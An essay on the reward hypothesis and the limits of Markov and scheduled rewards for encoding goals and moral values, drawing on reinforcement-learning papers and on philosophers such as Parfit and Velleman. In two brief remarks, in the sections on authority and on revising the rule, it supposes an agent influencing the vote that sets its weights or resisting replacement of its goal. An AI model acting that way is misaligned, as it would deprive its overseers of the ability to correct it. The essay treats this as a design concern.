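The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true. Suppose an agent ranks all possible histories, and lotteries between them, in a way that meets the conditions of coherence in Harsanyi's argument. Some utility function $u$ then represents the ranking, and a designer can turn it into rewards for single steps by paying out each increase in utility:

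$$r(x \mid h) = u(h, x) - u(h)$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far and $x$ is the next step. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. In the walk to school example, suppose the child has company for the first year and then, unpractised, goes alone for the second. This history is worth 8 after one year and 15 after two, so the second year's reward is 7. Any schedule known in advance defines a function of this kind. However, the agent may have to remember its entire past.

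A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, needs a fifth condition. When the same step is added before two different histories, the difference in value between them can shrink but cannot reverse. The parent's schedule breaks this condition. For an unpractised child, company is worth 1.6 more than going alone in year 1. If a year of company comes before both options, they fall in year 2, and going alone is worth 2 more. No discount factor between 0 and 1 turns 1.6 into −2. Adding the year to the state solves the problem, because company in year 1 and company in year 2 then count as different steps.

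Some tasks defeat even a reward that can see the date. In a constructed example, a tutor has a free hour on Monday and another on Tuesday, and each hour must go to Ana or Ben. Either order is acceptable, as long as each child gets one hour. Let $m$ be the reward for a choice on Monday and $t$ the reward for a choice on Tuesday. Then

$$(m_{Ana} + t_{Ben}) + (m_{Ben} + t_{Ana}) = (m_{Ana} + t_{Ana}) + (m_{Ben} + t_{Ben})$$

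The left side adds the scores of the two fair plans, and the right side adds those of the two unfair plans. Because the sums are equal, the fair plans can't both score higher than the unfair ones. Changing the weights on Tuesday doesn't help, since the two days' rewards can already differ. The tutor has to remember which child came on Monday, and can then earn a reward on Tuesday for seeing the other one.

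The example adapts one from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), in which Alice has a task in mind and can instruct Bob, a learning agent, only through rewards. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of courses of events. For each kind, the paper proves that there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward function can express. On a grid, "always move in the same direction" is such a task if any of the four directions will do.

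These failures aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting there were some that no reward could express. Failures became more common when the acceptable policies differed a lot from one another. On the positive side, they give an efficient method that either builds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. (Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the theorem as if every finite environment contained an impossible task. That is too strong. With only one state, a designer can make any set of actions best by giving them all the same high reward.)

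Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single Markov reward can rank all policies as an agent with several objectives would only if the agent adds up its objectives with constant weights. Apart from trivial cases, no such reward can reproduce the ranking of an agent that orders its objectives by priority, tries to improve whichever objective is doing worst, or pursues profit only after safety reaches a threshold. The proof requires the reward to rank every policy correctly. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy best, a suitable one would exist for any policy that always picks the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because agents in complicated environments seldom find the best policy, so the order of the others matters.

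Including more of the agent's history in the state fixes some of these failures. For example, a cautious agent may prefer a guaranteed payoff of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, and whether it should gamble can depend on how much it has already collected. An ordinary reward function can express this if the state includes the running total.

Memory doesn't help when the objective depends on averages across possible outcomes. Suppose there is one place at a summer camp, and the aim is to maximize the lower of Ana's and Ben's expected benefits. Giving the place to either child leaves the other with an expected benefit of 0, while a coin toss gives each of them half a place on average. The coin toss is therefore better than both of its possible results. A utility function over who goes to camp can't rank the toss above both results, because the toss's expected utility is the average of theirs, unless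 the function also assigns extra utility to the toss itself.

Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions about what must remain possible, such as "always be able to return to the start". If the designer knows the environment, a reward can penalize every state that the agent can't return from. But no single reward does this in all environments, so a designer who doesn't know the environment can't write the reward in advance.

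A designer can express more objectives with several reward numbers than with one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a list of rewards that picks it out. For the tutor, it is enough to count Ana's and Ben's hours separately and require at least one hour for each. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and orders them by what they can express.

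Neither changing weights nor a fixed utility function can represent incomparable values. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject such values. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of justice and mercy, where someone may have no preference between the two, which is different from finding them equally good. Any set of weights turns an act of justice and an act of mercy into numbers, so one always ranks higher or they tie, and changing the weights later can only change which of these results holds.

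### What the match leaves out

Suppose a parent gives safety a weight of 0.8 and independence 0.2 until a child's tenth birthday, then gives each 0.5. The parent might have any of several reasons for the change. This hypothetical table shows what happens under each reason if a promised pedestrian crossing opens a year late.

| Reason for the change | If the crossing is late | Who could properly move the date |
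|---|---|---|
| Children of ten are entitled to more freedom | The weights still change | Whoever sets the age of entitlement |
| The crossing should open that week | The change waits | Anyone who learns the new opening date |
| The parent expects to be less anxious by then | The weights change if the anxiety has gone | The parent |

Augmenting the state with the date gives the same plan in all three cases. This works if events go as expected, but the cases call for different plans if the crossing is late. A designer who knows that the crossing is the reason can put the crossing into the state instead of the date, and the agent will then wait. But the designer has to know the reason beforehand, because nobody can infer it from the numbers.

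The second row describes a change in circumstances and the third a change in the parent, and this difference affects how the parent should plan. A parent who learns about the crossing should take it into account now, but one who expects to become less anxious may wonder whether the calmer judgment will be wiser or just more careless, and whether to plan by it at all.

A fixed utility function also doesn't establish who has the authority to revise the weights. It can include a clause such as "if the school's governors vote for new weights, use them", but this covers only votes the designer foresaw, and it may give the agent a reason to influence the vote, as with the shutdown button. The clause also doesn't establish that the governors are the right people to vote. A weight schedule doesn't establish authority either. In Idaho, the power to declare a crisis came from law and an agreed procedure,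 and two columns of weights would not have supplied it.

### Whether timing matters in itself

Several philosophers have argued that a good or a harm never counts for more or less just because of when it happens. Henry Sidgwick defended this view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), and John Rawls adopted it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), both for a single life and for relations between generations. They accepted giving a later benefit less weight because it is less certain.

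In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compares distance in time with distance in space. He imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The injury is as bad as it would be today, just as it would be as bad a hundred miles away. Parfit accepts that distant effects are often harder to predict and that later people may be richer, but he wants to count those facts directly because they don't always accompany distance in time. Some effects a century away are nearly certain, and some later people will be poor.

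On this view, pure time preference is the objectionable part of the Green Book's discount rate. Even at 0.5% a year, it makes a harm in a hundred years count only about 61% as much as the same harm today.

Promises seem to be a counterexample. A promise to meet a friend at six on Friday gives someone a reason to be there then, but not on Thursday. Roles work similarly. A guardian decides for a child until the child comes of age, and a doctor's duty to a patient begins when the doctor takes the patient on. In each case a moral consideration starts with no weight, gains a great deal, and later loses it.

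A defender of neutrality can test this by imagining the whole episode, including the promise, ten years later. The obligation would be just as strong, so it comes from the promise, which happened to be about a date, and not from the date itself. Pure time preference fails this test because it gives the later episode less weight.

J. David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) raises a harder case. It compares a life that starts badly and improves with one that starts well and declines, where well-being summed over time is the same in both. Many people think the improving life is better. A weight schedule can imitate this judgment. In a constructed example, one person's well-being over four periods is 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another's is 8, 6, 4 and 2. Equal weights of 1 give both lives 20. Weights of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 give the improving life 22 and the declining life 18.

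But Velleman's explanation doesn't fit any such schedule. He describes ten unhappy years of marriage followed by a period of contentment. In one version, the couple divorce and the person finds happiness with someone else. In the other, the couple learn from their troubles how to live together, and the later happiness grows out of the bad years. Velleman thinks the second life may go better even if every year is as good as its counterpart in the first. Any weights attached to years would give the two lives equal scores. A utility function over whole histories can score them differently because it can depend on how one period led to another.

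A skeptic can reply that it is hard to imagine the years as equally good. The couple who learned from their troubles probably look back on them with some satisfaction, which makes their later years better, and people may be responding to that satisfaction. Even if Velleman is right, his case is an objection to adding up separate years, not to neutrality about dates, since moving either life ten years later wouldn't make it better or worse.

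### One principle applied to new facts

Many apparent changes of priority turn out to be a single principle whose inputs have changed.

| What seems to change | What stays the same | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| A parent stops walking a child to school | Weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for independence | The child is practised |
| A hospital turns away a patient it would have treated last month | The value of treating each patient | Ventilators have a higher shadow price |
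| A government counts an extra pound for less | The rule linking a pound's value to income | People are richer |
| A guardian stops making decisions for someone | Adults decide for themselves | The person has come of age |

In the first row, the same weights favor company for an unpractised child and going alone for a practised one. A neighbor might wrongly conclude that the parent now cares more about independence.

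This kind of redescription can become too easy. "Weight safety at 0.8 until Tuesday and at 0.5 afterwards" is also a single rule that never changes, but it explains nothing, because it gives no reason for the switch except the day. A real principle bases the change on a fact that people can check separately, and it also applies to cases that nobody had in mind when writing it. If the new crossing justifies letting a child walk alone, it also justifies letting the child next door walk alone, and that justification ends if the crossing closes.

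Pure time preference remains after every such redescription, because no further fact explains it. Some changes of conviction remain too. Someone may come to believe that the suffering of farm animals matters a great deal without learning anything new about animals. If an argument persuaded them, the change still resembles learning, and a fixed aim of doing what is right, combined with uncertainty about what that is, can represent it. But if Pyotr took on a landowner's values through comfort and habit, the older man has no new evidence to offer the younger one, and a model with changing weights describes him more accurately than one in which he discovers what he valued all along.

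### Inspecting, contesting and revising the rule

Abel and Ho distinguish the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists do with sentences. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" lead to nearly the same behavior, but the second is easier to plan from because a person can start with one dish instead of a long list of restaurants to avoid. Similarly, a weight schedule can be easier or harder to plan from than an equivalent fixed function.

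A schedule with two phases and two objectives can be written down as four weights and a breakpoint. A problem with two states and two actions has about a million possible histories after ten steps, so designers use formulas instead of listing a utility for each history. Some of these formulas are easy to read. For example, triage by shadow price needs only one value per patient and the number of ventilators.

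The index card can still mislead. A doctor who reads that survival has a weight of 0.8 from day 2 would expect the hospital to save more lives, and wouldn't guess that the agent will hurry on day 1 to treat the patient with less to gain. Somebody has to run the planner across the breakpoint to find that out. Under a fixed utility function, the same exchange rate between duty and survival applies on both days, so there is less to check.

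A schedule does give people who disagree with it something definite to object to, such as a date that is too early or a weight that is too low. But a fixed principle makes it easier to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Parents can check whether the crossing is open, then argue about how much risk is worth taking. A rule that only gives a date combines both questions without stating either.

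Both kinds of reward function are awkward to revise. If the weights were scheduled to change, an agent that planned for the old second phase may already have made choices that can't be undone. Replacing a fixed utility function means replacing the agent's whole goal, which a capable agent may have reason to prevent. A fixed function that depends on recorded facts will need fewer revisions. When more ventilators arrive, for example, the value it assigns to each one falls without anyone declaring a new phase. But if the public comes to think that consent should count for more, the function won't reflect that until somebody rewrites it.

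### Ranks, constraints and limits

Designers who want to avoid trading one objective against another can rank the objectives, so that the agent considers a lower one only to break ties on those above it. In the walk to school, company scores 10 for safety and going alone never scores more than 9, so an agent that ranks safety first always chooses company, and independence never affects its choice.

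Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that no single ranking suits every situation. They use the familiar example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and passes a drowning child on the way. Saving the child matters more than keeping the promise. But a promise may matter more than somebody's welfare if, for instance, a thousand people's livelihoods depend on it and breaking it would only spare one person mild discomfort. An agent with a fixed ranking can't allow for both cases.

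A constraint lets the agent pursue one objective freely once another is good enough. If each year's safety score must be at least 9, the parent may let a practised child walk alone. But children in this example become practised only by walking alone, which scores 6 the first time, so the parent can never let the child do it.

The designer could instead constrain the average. Bowling and colleagues show that such a constraint can break the coherence conditions. For example, a hypothetical courier might want to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping the chance of an accident at or below 10%.

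| Plan | Expected deliveries | Chance of an accident | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 0% | Yes |
| Fast | 8 | 20% | No |
| Coin toss between careful and staying home | 2.5 | 0% | Yes |
| Coin toss between fast and staying home | 4 | 10% | Yes |

The courier prefers careful driving to fast driving. But they prefer a coin toss between staying home and driving fast to a coin toss between staying home and driving carefully. The days at home offset the dangerous days in the average, but they don't help anyone who is hit on a dangerous day.

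Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, address this by limiting violations within each episode, meaning one complete run of a task. They trained agents on Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. With a limit of $k$ kills, the utility of an episode is

$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - v$$

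where $R$ is the game score, $v$ is the number of kills and $\sigma$ is a smooth switch that goes from 0 to 1. When $k$ is 1 and the score is 30, the utility is 30 with no kills, 28.9 with one and −1.9 with two. The first kill costs about 1 point and the second about 31. This is a fixed utility function, yet the agent's effective weight on killing jumps after the first death, as it would under a schedule triggered by a record of the past. The agent observes its running totals, and its reward at each step is the increase in $u$, the same device that Bowling and colleagues use for whole histories.

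Singh and colleagues compared this agent with others trained using a fixed penalty for each kill, a weighted sum of score and kills, or a cap on average kills. To enforce the cap, the training program keeps raising or lowering the penalty until the average meets it. An agent with no restriction scored 37.1 and killed in 95% of episodes. The next table shows three agents with similar scores.

| Method | Average score | Episodes with a kill | Episodes with more than one | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
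|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Cap on the average | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Limit of one per episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The limit kept nearly every episode to one kill without scoring lower than the cap. On average score and average violations, the methods all lay along the same curve, so reporting only averages would have hidden the difference. Memory alone doesn't explain the difference. Singh and colleagues gave the running totals to an agent that still maximized a weighted sum, and its worst episodes were about as bad as those of an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a similar score. That makes sense, because past kills don't affect what a weighted-sum agent should do next.

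The limit has a small advantage over the cap in this table. The advantage was larger in a second task, where the agent was allowed to harvest only a certain amount of wood. The agent with a limit exceeded this allowance by more than one unit in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with a cap. The second task is weaker evidence, because one training run collapsed and the agent had little reason to use its allowance. All the results come from a single game, with three training runs for each setting.

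The agent with the limit also killed in 56% of episodes, compared with 48% for the agent with the cap. It acts as if the first kill carries almost no penalty, which is reasonable for a minor breach but much less so for a serious one. Singh and colleagues also trained a version with a limit of zero, which almost never killed and scored 30.9.

Outside a game, somebody also has to decide when an episode ends. If a delivery robot may break one traffic rule a day, it can break one at 11:50 p.m. and another at 12:10 a.m. Each reset is a breakpoint, and choosing between a daily and a yearly limit is as much a moral decision as choosing how many violations to allow.

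### Whether rewards can stand for moral reasons

All these designs assume that numbers can represent what matters morally. Knoks and Slavkovik test this assumption against philosophical work on reasons. A reason counts for or against an action, but the verdict depends on all the reasons together. A positive reward resembles a reason for an action, and a negative reward a reason against it.

It is difficult to represent reasons with an ordinary reward function because it gives each action just one number, while there are usually several reasons for and against the same action. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and it isn't obvious that one can always add them up.

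In the drowning child case, suppose saving the child scores 100 and breaking the promise scores −5, for a total of 95. The rescuer still has something to apologize for, because the promise still matters even though it was outweighed. An agent that keeps only the total can't tell this rescue from one worth 95 in which nobody broke a promise. Giving each value its own reward preserves the difference, which Knoks and Slavkovik count in favor of designs with several objectives.

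Their objection to fixed rankings also supports letting weights vary with the situation, which a weight schedule can do. But they also think a moral agent should be able to explain its verdict by citing the reasons behind it, and explaining why those facts are reasons takes a moral theory. With separate weighted objectives, an agent can report that it chose company for an unpractised child because the gain in safety, worth 3.2 points after weighting, outweighed the loss of independence, worth 1.6. It can't use its weights to explain why safety should count four times as much as independence at age nine but no more than independence at age ten.

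Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss an agent that plays Pac-Man by switching between two policies, one that maximizes points and one learned from demonstrations in which the player avoids eating ghosts. At each step, another program decides which policy to follow. The designers can adjust how often the agent avoids eating them. But the rewards behind the second policy mix ordinary game points with the intended moral penalties, so there is no separate moral standard for judging whether the agent switched at the right time.
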